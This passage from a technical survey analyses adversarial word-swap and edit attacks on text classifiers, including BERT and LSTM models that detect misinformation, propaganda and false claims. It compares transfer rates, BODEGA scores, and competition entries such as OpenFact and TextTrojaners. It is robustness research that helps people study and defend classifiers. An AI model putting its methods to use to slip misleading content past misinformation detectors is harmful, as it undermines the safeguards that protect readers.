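They illustrate this with two targets, A and B, and a substitute C. A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%. Of the altered texts made on C, 70% fool A and 50% fool B. The raw rates suggest that C's texts transfer better to A, but the differences from the base rates point the other way:

- C to A: 70% − 90% = −20 points
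- C to B: 50% − 60% = −10 points

C's texts fool B almost as often as texts from a second copy of B would, but they fool A much less often than texts from a second copy of A would. C is therefore a better stand-in for B than for A, although its texts fool A more often. Yuan and colleagues report this gap without the minus sign, so a smaller number means better transfer. They use it only to compare the effects of architecture, tokenisation and other factors. For individual pairs of model types they report raw rates, and a low rate may reflect a robust target, a poor substitute or both.

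Subtraction also has a drawback, because the gap can never exceed the base rate, however poor the substitute. Suppose one target has a base rate of 90% and a measured rate of 75%, while another has a base rate of 30% and a measured rate of 18%. Transfer to the second target is better by subtraction (a gap of 12 points instead of 15) but worse by division (60% of the base rate instead of 83%). The two methods agree in Yuan and colleagues' example, where the gaps are 20 and 10 points and the ratios are 78% (70/90) and 83% (50/60).

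The base rate also means something slightly different for BERT than for an LSTM. Two LSTMs with different random starts may have few initial parameters in common, whereas two BERT classifiers normally start from the same pre-trained model, and only the small classification layer starts at random. The two BERT copies are therefore probably more alike, which would raise BERT's base rate.

Gu and colleagues describe a related measure, used mainly for images, that compares a transfer attack with a direct attack on the target. It is the change in the target's output caused by an alteration made on the substitute, divided by the change caused by an alteration made directly against the target. A value near 1 means the transfer attack changes the output about as much as the direct attack does. Researchers can calculate it only if they can also attack the target directly.

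### Several tries per text

The rates so far assume one altered version of each text. SEP-Attack, the transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, gets K = 10 tries and needs only one to succeed. If each version has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each of K = 10 texts independently has a probability p = 0.1 of fooling the target, and the attack counts as successful when at least one does, its success rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A success rate of 50% would require each text to work only 6.7% of the time.

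Real tries are not independent, because all ten versions come from the same original and the same substitutes, and may share many word swaps. If the first fails because the target classifies that review with very high confidence, the other nine will probably fail too. Suppose that each version has a 20% chance of success on half of the reviews and no chance on the rest. The average chance per version is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls to half of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 45%. In the extreme case, all ten versions work on a tenth of the reviews and none works on the others, so the success rate stays at 10% despite the nine extra tries. SEP-Attack gives the substitutes different weights to make its versions differ, which should bring it closer to the independent case.

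The success rate therefore has to be reported with the number of tries allowed. Ten tries can greatly help an attack designed to produce varied versions of each text, but they don't help one that produces a single version. Allowing ten tries is realistic for a sender who needs one message in ten to get through, but not for someone who can submit a text only once.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, query-based attacks get 100 queries per text and have to use some of them to rank the words. SEP-Attack ranks the words using its substitute models instead.

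### When two rates are comparable

Comparing the transfer rates from two experiments makes sense only if five conditions match:

- the share of words the attacker may change
- the other constraints on the edits
- the number of tries per text
- the overlap between the training data of the substitutes and the target
- whether the substitutes include the target's architecture or a close relative of it

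HAWR, an attack by Yuan and colleagues that applies ready-made word-replacement rules, fooled BERT on 33.0% of AG News texts in their tests, but on only 22.4% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues let it change up to 30% of the words and made one version of each text, while Liu and colleagues set the limit at 15% and allowed ten tries. The stricter limit should lower the success rate, and the extra tries should raise it if HAWR can make use of them. The two groups also trained their own classifiers and learned the rules from different substitute models, so the published numbers do not show how much each difference contributed.

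Attacks with the same name can have different constraints. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses a language model to reject words that do not fit their context. Yuan and colleagues found that this filter removed about 65% of the candidate words, and they ran the attack without it to make it comparable with PWWS, which has no such filter. The rates they report for the genetic attack are therefore for a less constrained version than the original.

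In most transfer experiments, the attacker has the target's training data or a model trained on it. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that this is true of recent work on images, with few exceptions. Yuan and colleagues likewise trained all 63 of their text classifiers on the standard training set for each dataset. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker can usually collect plenty of somewhat similar data, but not data from the same source as the target's private training set. They found little work on that case.

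Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, estimated how much overlap in training data matters for images. They collected about two million pictures from the web, trained four substitutes on part of this collection, and attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The targets' accuracy fell by 58 to 61 percentage points. When they instead used substitutes with the same four architectures trained on ImageNet, it fell by 72 points. Data overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the ImageNet substitutes also shared the targets' 1,000 classes, while the others had at most 25. The size of the effect may also differ for text.

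A substitute can also overlap with the target because it was trained on the target's outputs. He et al. trained their substitute on the labels and probabilities that the target gave to news articles from another source. For AG News, this took about 112,000 queries, and 47.5% of the altered texts then fooled the target. With five times as many queries, the rate rose to 53.6%. These rates are not comparable with those from a substitute trained without the target's outputs.

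He and colleagues also varied the architecture, using two sizes of BERT:

| Target | Same size of BERT as substitute | Other size as substitute |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47.5% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | 59.3% | 42.7% |

The attack introduced typing errors instead of swapping words, so the exact numbers may not carry over to word-level attacks. But changing the model's size within one family lowered the rate by 10 to 17 points, and an experiment that leaves the target's exact architecture in the ensemble could overstate transfer by at least as much. Liu and colleagues remove the target's architecture from their ensemble, but "unseen" is still a stricter condition for the LSTM than for BERT. When BERT is the target, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa remain in the ensemble, whereas no other network of the LSTM's kind is there when the LSTM is the target.

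A target model can influence an attack without belonging to the ensemble. Yuan and colleagues chose their ensembles with a search that favoured models whose altered texts transferred well to the rest of the pool, then measured transfer rates on the remaining models in that pool. The attack never used those models' scores to alter a text, but their outputs had helped determine which models were in the ensemble. A cleaner test would measure transfer on models that were also kept out of the search.

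Suya and colleagues also compare transfer attacks under equal computing time. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps on the substitute model, although some attacks may take much less time per step than others. When given equal time, some attacks could run for more steps and reached higher success rates.

### The BODEGA score

Success rates record only whether the label changed, and leave similarity to a fixed limit. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, argue that no such limit suits every task. They work with misinformation classifiers, and ask how many words one can swap in a real news story before it stops being credible. Their BODEGA score gives each altered text a mark for similarity, provided that it changes the classifier's decision:

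BODEGA = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text),

where the edit distance is the smallest number of characters one must add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other.

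The earlier example, "This clever little film kept me smiling", has 39 characters. Changing "clever" to "smart" requires six character edits, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/39, or about 0.85. If the BLEURT score is 0.90 and the classifier changes its decision, the score is 1 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.76. If the decision stays the same, the score is 0. An attack's score is the average over all the texts, including the failures. If this attack scores 0.76 on one review, 0.50 on another and 0 on two more, its BODEGA score is 0.315.

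*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition between attacks. The entry from Lewoniewski and colleagues changed every decision of a BERT fact-checking classifier, with an average semantic similarity of 0.83 and an average character similarity of 0.97. The product of the two similarities is about 0.80, which matches the entry's published score.

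Attacks that succeed by rewriting nearly the whole text score low. In the experiments of Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, one paraphrasing attack changed 82% of decisions about biased news articles but scored 0.00, because almost nothing of the original articles was left. The character term is less suitable for word swaps, since it depends on spelling, not meaning. Replacing "film" with "movie" lowers it more than replacing "possible" with "impossible", and only BLEURT can correct for that.

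The BODEGA score measures the quality of an attack, not its transfer, because the attacks query the same classifier that supplies the confusion term. The benchmark records the number of queries but doesn't limit it. In the untargeted version, any changed decision counts, even one that corrects an error. Researchers could take the confusion term from a classifier the attack never queried, but the score would still combine transfer with similarity. A score of 0.40 could come from an attack that fools the unseen classifier on half of the texts with a combined similarity of 0.80, or on 80% of them with a similarity of 0.50.

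## Experiments that widen the choice of edits while querying the target

An attack that can choose from more edits should succeed more often, though it may also need more queries. Researchers have mostly tested this with attacks that query their target throughout.

### CLARE with one kind of edit and with three

Li and colleagues ran CLARE against a BERT classifier on 1,000 AG News texts, with each kind of edit alone and with all three together.

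| Edits allowed | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 | 95.3 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 | 85.6 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 | 93.1 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 | 86.0 |

When CLARE can replace, insert and merge words, its success rate is 11 percentage points higher than with insertions alone, and it changes slightly fewer words. Merging is the least effective of the three edits, partly because CLARE merges only noun phrases and so has fewer places to use it.

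If the three kinds of edit failed independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.528 × 0.333 × 0.319 of the texts, or about 94%. The actual figure is 79.1%, so many texts that resist one kind of edit probably resist the others. The comparison is rough because CLARE can mix edits within one text and so succeed where each kind alone would fail. It also keeps only one edit per position, so it may occasionally fail on a text where insertions alone would have succeeded. If the gain from mixing outweighs this loss, the comparison understates how much the failures overlap.

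The overlap may arise because all three kinds of edit tend to affect the same words. On AG News, 64% of CLARE's replacements changed nouns, about 48% of its insertions went into noun phrases, and its merges can occur only there. Li and colleagues suspect that topic classifiers depend heavily on a few characteristic nouns. A football report that mentions a striker, a league and a penalty will probably still look like sport if an edit replaces one of these words or adds another beside it.

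CLARE's extra kinds of edit explain only part of its lead over earlier attacks. BERT-Attack, which only replaces words, succeeded on 63.4% of the same texts, about three points less than CLARE with replacements only. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to CLARE choosing the word and the position together. The choice of masked language model made little difference, since CLARE still reached 78.4% using BERT instead of RoBERTa. That leaves about 12 of the 16 points between BERT-Attack and the full CLARE for insertions and merges.

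### Variety or looser constraints

Weakening an attack's constraints also gives it more edits to choose from. Li and colleagues removed CLARE's two main constraints one at a time. Without the similarity threshold, success rose from 79.1% to 82.4% and average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Without the minimum probability from the masked model, success rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 86.0 to 162.8 (the original stories have a perplexity of 62.8). Similarity fell to 0.61, and the altered texts had four times as many new grammatical errors.

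The probability threshold severely limits the choice of words. With a threshold of 0.005, as in the worked example, at most 200 words can pass at any gap, because the probabilities of all words add up to one. Without the threshold, CLARE can try the model's whole vocabulary.

Dropping the threshold raised the success rate by 17 points, while adding insertions and merges to replacements raised it by 12. But the 17-point gain came from words that fit their sentences badly, so the success rates alone would make the looser attack look like the better one. The 12-point gain came from a wider variety of edits and did little harm to quality. Perplexity stayed at about 86, similarity rose, and CLARE changed fewer words, though new grammatical errors increased from 0.10 to 0.17 per text.

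Allowing more kinds of edit does not guarantee a higher success rate. Ni and colleagues compared CLARE with PWWS, which only swaps words for WordNet synonyms, on four datasets with two classifiers each. PWWS had the higher success rate in five of the eight tests. Against a BERT-family classifier on AG News, it succeeded on 76.8% of texts and CLARE on 71.3%, although PWWS changed more words and its texts were less fluent. A wide choice of edits also helps little unless the attack chooses well among them. Fraud's Bargain Attack, for instance, lost most of its successes when its acceptance rule was removed.

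### More replacement words and a wider search

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) only swaps words, but it combines up to 50 candidates from word vectors with up to 50 from BERT. It uses beam search, normally keeping ten versions of the text at each step. These versions remain candidates in the next step, so the attack can leave a word unchanged if no replacement helps.

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results against BERT on MR, the dataset of short film reviews. They do not state every setting for the middle two rows, but the query counts match those of their other tests closely enough to identify the missing settings.

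| Source of candidates | Versions kept | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 1 | 89.0% | 15.5% | 101 |
| Word vectors | 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 516 |
| Word vectors and BERT | 1 | 95.3% | 11.7% | 140 |
| Word vectors and BERT | 10 | 97.9% | 9.7% | 650 |

In this experiment, better candidates raised the success rate more than a wider search did, and with far fewer extra queries. Adding BERT's words gained 6.3 points for about 39 more queries per text, while keeping ten versions gained 3.6 points for about 415 more.

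Most of the gain from the second source comes from the quality of BERT's words rather than from combining the two sources. With BERT alone, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews, and adding the word vectors raised this by only 1.7 points. Even that increase may come from having more words to choose from, since two sources supply up to twice as many as one. A test with 100 words from BERT alone would have shown whether the combination or the larger number of words was responsible.

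### The InCrediblAE competition

The largest comparison of such attacks is InCrediblAE, a competition that Przybyła and colleagues organised in 2024. Six teams attacked classifiers that detect biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours on Twitter and misinformation about COVID-19. Each of these five tasks had about 400 to 600 texts to alter and three target classifiers, based on a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa.

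The organisers trained the RoBERTa classifier adversarially, meaning that it also learned from altered texts with their correct labels. They trained it on ordinary texts, ran BERT-Attack on the training data, and trained it again on the originals and the altered texts that had fooled it. The teams received this classifier only a week before the deadline, but they could query it like the other two. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) note in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* that the rules did not limit the number of queries.

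The organisers ranked the entries by BODEGA score, which multiplies success by similarity, averaged over all 15 combinations of task and target. They included two older attacks for reference.

| Entry | Average score | Main edits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.7458 | word swaps, insertions, merges |
| TextTrojaners | 0.7074 | word swaps, removals |
| TurQUaz | 0.4859 | look-alike characters, split words |
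| Palöri | 0.4776 | word swaps |
| BERT-Attack (reference) | 0.4261 | word swaps |
| MMU_NLP | 0.3848 | word swaps, changed characters |
| SINAI | 0.3507 | look-alike characters |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | 0.2682 | changed characters |

The two leaders are far ahead, and both can do more than swap words. A higher score can come from greater similarity to the original text as well as from fooling the target more often. On biased news, BERT-Attack already changed 96% of the BERT classifier's decisions, and OpenFact changed all of them. That alone would have raised the score from 0.60 to about 0.62, but it rose to 0.91 because the automatic similarity score went from 0.64 to 0.92. Rumours were harder, and there OpenFact raised success from 44% to 78% and similarity from 0.43 to 0.86. However, human raters judged that only 11% of OpenFact's sampled fact-checking texts kept their meaning.

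### OpenFact's larger pool

Lewoniewski and colleagues began their entry, OpenFact, by changing two settings of BERT-Attack. They raised the number of substitutes per word from 36 to 72 and lowered the minimum score for a substitute from 0.3 to 0.2. The table gives the results against the BERT classifier on three tasks.

| Task | Success, old settings | Success, new settings | Queries, old settings | Queries, new settings |
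|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69% | 80% | 80 | 114 |
| COVID-19 | 75% | 78% | 158 | 244 |
| Rumours | 43% | 50% | 763 | 1,224 |

Over all 15 combinations of task and target, the success rate rose by five points on average. The figures for fact-checking with BERT are identical before and after, including the 145.93 queries per text, which looks like a clerical error. With twice as many substitutes, the attack should at least have used more queries on the 22% of texts where it failed.

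Lewoniewski and colleagues changed both settings at once, so it is unclear whether the larger number of substitutes or the lower threshold helped. The lower threshold did little visible harm, since average similarity fell by at most 0.01, but it may still have allowed the substitutes that produced the improvement.

The number of queries less than doubled because BERT-Attack stops as soon as the label changes. It therefore uses the additional queries mainly on difficult texts, where each query is less likely to produce a success. On propaganda, the old settings used about 116 queries per success. The new settings used 33 more queries per text and succeeded on 11 more texts in every hundred, or about 300 additional queries for each additional success.

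### Attack cascades

Lewoniewski and colleagues then built two cascades. The first starts with a further modified version of BERT-Attack, which tries 36 substitutes for every word and ranks the words by the largest effect any substitute had, so an important word with no useful replacement no longer ranks at the top. The attack replaces one word, then two, and so on up to seven, until the label changes. Later rounds draw on larger pools of substitutes, and the last can also use digits and punctuation marks. If this fails, the cascade runs a genetic algorithm with a population of 40, twice the usual size.

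On fact-checking with BERT, this cascade succeeded on 97% of texts, compared with 78% for BERT-Attack with the larger pool. Lewoniewski and colleagues do not report the first stage's success rate separately, so it is unknown how much the genetic algorithm contributed to the 19-point gain. The new ranking and the longer series of replacements may account for much of it.

The second cascade starts with a greedy search over synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and runs TextFooler on the texts where that search fails. On fact-checking, it succeeded slightly less often, on 94% of texts, but its BODEGA score was higher (0.74 instead of 0.66) because the altered texts stayed closer to the originals.

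The method that runs first strongly affects how close the altered texts stay to the originals, because it handles all the easy ones. On biased news, TextFooler alone produced texts with an average similarity of 0.44, whereas the cascade's texts averaged 0.92. The greedy search must have altered most of the cascade's texts, leaving few for TextFooler.

Lewoniewski and colleagues also ran CLARE alone on three of the five tasks. Each cell below gives the second cascade's BODEGA score, then CLARE's.

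| Task | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.62 |
| Fact-checking | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.80 |
| COVID-19 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.73 |

CLARE scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. The team submitted CLARE's texts for these tasks and the cascade's for biased news and rumours, where the texts are longer and the team had no time to run CLARE. Nine of OpenFact's 15 scores come from one attack with three kinds of edit, and six from a cascade, so OpenFact's first place is better evidence for mixing edits within an attack than for running attacks in turn. Part of CLARE's advantage may come from sending more queries. Lewoniewski and colleagues could not record the number of queries for either method, but CLARE needed nearly 30,000 per success in Belde and colleagues' tests on film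 reviews.

CLARE's largest lead over the cascade was against the RoBERTa classifier on propaganda, where CLARE succeeded on 93% of texts and the cascade on 82%. BERT-Attack succeeded on 32% there, compared with 70% against the ordinary BERT classifier. Perhaps training RoBERTa on BERT-Attack's texts protected it against swaps more than against insertions and merges. But on fact-checking, BERT-Attack did about as well against RoBERTa (79%) as against BERT (77%), so any such protection was not consistent across tasks.

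### BeamAttack with removals

TextTrojaners, which placed second, entered its own version of BeamAttack. At each step, the attack can replace a word with one that RoBERTa suggests, remove it, or leave it unchanged. If it keeps k versions of the text and tries b edits on each, it must score k × b new versions at every step after the first. For the hardest targets, the team used k = 60 and b = 80, which gives 4,800 new versions at each of those steps.

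The attack keeps searching after its first success, usually until ten altered texts fool the target, and then returns the one that the BLEURT network rates closest to the original. BLEURT also supplies the semantic part of the BODEGA score, so this selection directly improves the score by which the organisers ranked the attack.

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) tested how much search width matters. They attacked the RoBERTa classifier on 30 propaganda texts, always setting k equal to b.

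| k and b | Success rate | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 531 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1,334 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 7,152 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 16,500 |

At a width of 20, the attack already fools the classifier on every text, so a wider search can only help by finding altered texts closer to the originals. Widening the search from 20 to 100 took 12 times as many queries and raised the BODEGA score by 0.08. The team chose 60 for this classifier and task.

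Fazla and colleagues varied the width, the number of successful versions to collect and the method of ranking words, but they allowed removals in every test. The share of the success due to removals is therefore unknown. It may be small, since most successful texts differ from their originals by a single replaced word.

A search this wide also finds words that strongly affect a particular classifier, whether or not they suit the text. Among 6,503 successful texts, the attack introduced "advertisement" 488 times and "facts" 559 times. In one case it changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

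### Successors

Chen and colleagues replaced the hand-made cascade with a search for the best sequence of attacks. They argue that the strongest attacks often succeed on the same texts, so a strong attack may combine better with a weaker one. Suppose attack A succeeds on 70 of 100 texts and attack B on 65, including 60 of the texts A succeeds on. Together they succeed on 75. If attack C succeeds on only 40 texts, but A fails on 20 of those, A and C together succeed on 90.

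The OASIS program arranges three of seven label-only attacks in a sequence, with 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possibilities. It tests sequences on 100 film reviews against a BERT classifier. A genetic algorithm recombines the better sequences to find ones that succeed often and change few words, and a formula then picks the one that best balances these two goals. When the chosen sequence runs, each attack starts again from the original text with whatever remains of a shared query budget. The order matters partly because an attack that uses 80 of 100 queries before failing leaves only 20 for the next.

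Chen and colleagues report that the chosen sequence beats the single attacks and OpenFact's two cascades on other datasets and classifiers. The comparison with OpenFact is probably not entirely fair, because Lewoniewski and colleagues designed those cascades for targets that return probabilities and accept any number of queries.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) criticises the best InCrediblAE entries for sometimes sending several thousand queries per text, since a real service would block the sender. The paper's attack, TREPAT, can change more than single words. A large language model first rephrases the text in several ways. TREPAT then splits the rephrasings into small changes and applies them by beam search, under a limit on queries.

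Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) took almost the opposite approach in *Know Thine Enemy*. Their attack, XARELLO, considers only 20 replacements per word but learns from its earlier attempts which ones work on a given target. They report better altered texts with fewer queries than BERT-Attack, which starts afresh with each text. But XARELLO also needs queries to learn. On fact-checking, it trains on 3,200 texts and makes 20 passes through them, trying up to 25 replacements per text in each pass. That could take up to 1.6 million queries, or about 4,000 for each of the 405 texts it attacks afterwards. Learning is therefore worthwhile mainly for an attacker who wants to alter a great many texts for the same target.

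### The missing test of transfer

These experiments measured success rates on targets that the attacks had queried, including InCrediblAE's RoBERTa classifier. The teams could not prepare for that classifier in advance, but they could attack it directly once they had it, and TextTrojaners sent it more than 15,000 queries per text on the rumour task. Good results against all three targets show that the method works on each of them, but do not establish that a text made for one also fools another. Fazla and colleagues describe their comparison of targets as a source of insight into transfer, but they too made new texts for each classifier.

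A wider choice of edits could help transfer by letting the attack succeed with a mild, general change that other classifiers also misclassify. But it also gives the attack more chances to find a word like "advertisement", which could harm transfer because the word may work only because of something one classifier learned.

A few studies come close to testing whether a wider choice of edits improves transfer. Zhu and colleagues tested texts made against BERT on a CNN and an LSTM, and BeamAttack's texts fooled these classifiers more often than those of other attacks. BeamAttack draws on two sources of words but makes only one kind of edit. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that can replace pairs of words as well as single ones. In a test of 1,000 texts made against one CNN, this attack transferred better than its rivals to an LSTM and three variants of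 that CNN. The variants closely resemble the original, differing only in details such as one extra layer. In both studies the rival attacks also differ in their search methods, so the results do not isolate the effect of a wider choice of edits.

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) is a clearer example of mixing kinds of edit. The attack selects synonym-swapped sentences that fool at least two substitute models, then tries them on a target with a different architecture or different training data. If the swaps fail, it also replaces letters with look-alike characters. The paper argues that the combination works on more types of model, and supports this with example sentences. A second attempt can also raise the success rate even if the new kind of edit is no better than the first.

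SEP-Attack, the recent transfer attack by Liu and colleagues, only swaps words. No published study seems to have repeated CLARE's ablation under transfer. Such a study would create texts against a substitute model, using each kind of edit alone and then all three together, and count how many texts in each set fool a classifier the attack has never queried.

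## Experiments that carry altered texts from one classifier to another

The simplest test of transfer uses one substitute model and one target. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues ran such a test for every pair of 63 classifiers. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on that scale, so it is still the best evidence on which differences between models hinder transfer, although most of the classifiers are now outdated.

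### Sixty-three classifiers

Three of the classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The other sixty are CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read the text in both directions. They have one to six layers and take in words, characters or both. The word-based models use word vectors (embeddings) that either start with random values or come from the public collections GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The models that take in both words and characters all get their embeddings from ELMo, a network already trained on a large body of text.

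Yuan and colleagues attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 from MR, once with PWWS and once with the genetic attack. For each classifier, they randomly picked 500 altered texts that had fooled it and tried them on the other classifiers.

They then compared classifiers that differ in only one respect. For example, when the target was a two-layer, word-based LSTM with random embeddings, they measured the effect of architecture using texts made on a CNN and a BiLSTM with the same settings. They measured the effect of embeddings using texts made on two-layer LSTMs with GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The base rate is the transfer rate between two copies of the target, and the table shows how many percentage points below it the transfer rate fell on average. Capacity means the number of layers.

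| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The four factors come in the same order in every column. One substitute, a four-layer, word-based CNN with word2vec embeddings, illustrates how much they matter. These are raw transfer rates for the texts made on it:

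| Target | Share of texts that fooled it |
|---|---|
| The same kind of CNN, trained again | 67% |
| The same, with two layers | 69% |
| The same, with six layers | 67% |
| The same, with GloVe embeddings | 51% |
| A BiLSTM with the same settings | 41% |
| A four-layer CNN that takes in characters | 22% |
| BERT | 12% |

The average loss of 28.6 points for tokenisation probably includes some effect of embeddings, because the models that take in both words and characters also use ELMo's pre-trained embeddings. Comparing character-based models with word-based models that have random embeddings separates the two effects better. With PWWS on AG News, texts made on these word-based models fooled character-based ones 21.4% of the time, compared with 38.6% for texts made on other character-based models. In the other direction, the rates were 26.1% and 45.7%. Different tokenisation therefore lowered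 the rate by 17 to 20 points, about as much as a different architecture did. But these rates average over pairs with different architectures and depths, which may narrow the gap.

### The genetic attack

The gaps are much smaller with the genetic attack. None exceeds five points, and none on AG News exceeds three. The choice of substitute therefore matters a great deal with PWWS but very little with the genetic attack.

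A small gap between how often the genetic attack's texts fool a second copy of the same classifier and how often they fool other kinds does not mean that the attack transfers well. The gap would also be small if the texts seldom fooled even the second copy.

The search method may explain the difference between the two attacks. PWWS chooses words and replacements by their measured effect on one classifier, so its swaps may depend heavily on that classifier's peculiarities. The genetic attack starts from random swaps and may find ones that work on more classifiers. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also ran the genetic attack without its usual language-model filter, so the small gaps may not hold for the original version.

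### The transfer matrix

Yuan and colleagues also averaged the raw transfer rates by architecture. The table gives their results for PWWS on AG News, with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT grouped as the BERT family.

| Texts made on | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
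| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Altered texts transfer better from the BERT family to LSTMs (35.7% fool the target) than from LSTMs to the BERT family (19.0%). Texts made by attacking one member of the BERT family fool the family 39.6% of the time, so an attacker targeting a BERT-family model succeeds about twice as often with a substitute from that family as with an LSTM.

Texts altered to fool word-based CNNs and LSTMs transferred at different rates within the BERT family, typically fooling BERT 10% to 13% of the time, RoBERTa 15% to 20% and ALBERT 19% to 25%.

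The table gives little support to Yuan and colleagues' claim that texts made on the BERT family transfer slightly worse than others. Against CNNs, these texts succeed 34.8% of the time, between the rates for texts from LSTMs and BiLSTMs. They succeed 32.8% of the time against character-based models and 40.8% against models with ELMo embeddings, in both cases more often than texts from any other group except the target's own.

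The asymmetry also looks smaller when counted from the original texts, because BERT is harder to attack. In a separate test on AG News, where PWWS could change at most 30% of the words, it succeeded on 64.1% of texts against an LSTM and 33.2% against BERT. At those rates, attacking the LSTM with 1,000 texts would produce 641 successful altered texts, about 122 of which would also fool BERT. Attacking BERT would produce 332, about 119 of which would also fool the LSTM. The comparison is rough, since the transfer experiment needed 500 successes per substitute and must have allowed more changes.

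Yuan and colleagues attribute the BERT family's robustness to the way its members spread their "attention" over the words of a text, which they measure by word importance rather than by the attention weights inside BERT. If a classifier draws on many words, changing a few should matter less. In their example, a news item headlined "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", most of the classifiers depend mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing "Storage" with "depot" lowered the log probability of the true label by 6.38 in one word-based model, dividing the probability by nearly 600. In the BERT family, the log probability changed by about 0.01 or less. But this is a single news item, and "depot" had almost no effect on some of the word-based models either.

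### Other tests with one substitute

Papers that introduce an attack often include a small transfer test. Most report the target's accuracy on texts that fooled the substitute, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

The next table compares tests that carry altered texts between BERT and an LSTM or BiLSTM. The TextFooler results come from that attack's original experiments, and the BERT-Attack results come from *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced it. Zang and colleagues tested their particle swarm attack on IMDB and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels, and *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes one that uses beam search.

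| Attack | Dataset | Made on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 83% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 78% |
| Particle swarm | IMDB | BiLSTM | BERT | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Particle swarm | IMDB | BERT | BiLSTM | 89.2% | 78.4% |
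| Particle swarm | SST-2 | BiLSTM | BERT | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| Particle swarm | SST-2 | BERT | BiLSTM | 83.5% | 58.1% |
| LimeAttack | MR | BERT | LSTM | 78.0% | 58.4% |
| Beam search | Yelp | BERT | LSTM | 96.0% | 52.5% |

The falls in accuracy are approximate because the "before" figures cover a general test set, while the "after" figures cover only texts that fooled the substitute. For the particle swarm and beam search, the "before" figures come from other papers' tests of the same kinds of classifier.

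A direct attack lowers accuracy far more than most of these transfers do. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% when it could query BERT, but the texts it made by attacking an LSTM left BERT at 87.9%. Its most successful transfer was from the LSTM to a CNN, whose accuracy fell from 89.2% to 74.9%.

With TextFooler and BERT-Attack, texts altered to fool BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy more than texts altered to fool the LSTM lowered BERT's, as in the matrix above. With the particle swarm attack, BERT lost more accuracy than the BiLSTM on IMDB (15 points compared with 11), and the two lost about the same on SST-2. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the attack or the dataset.

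Texts altered by the particle swarm attack transferred better on the short sentences of SST-2 than on IMDB, perhaps because a long review may leave the second classifier enough unaltered words to find the right label. But length cannot be the only factor, because Yelp reviews are also long and the beam-search attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy on them to barely above chance.

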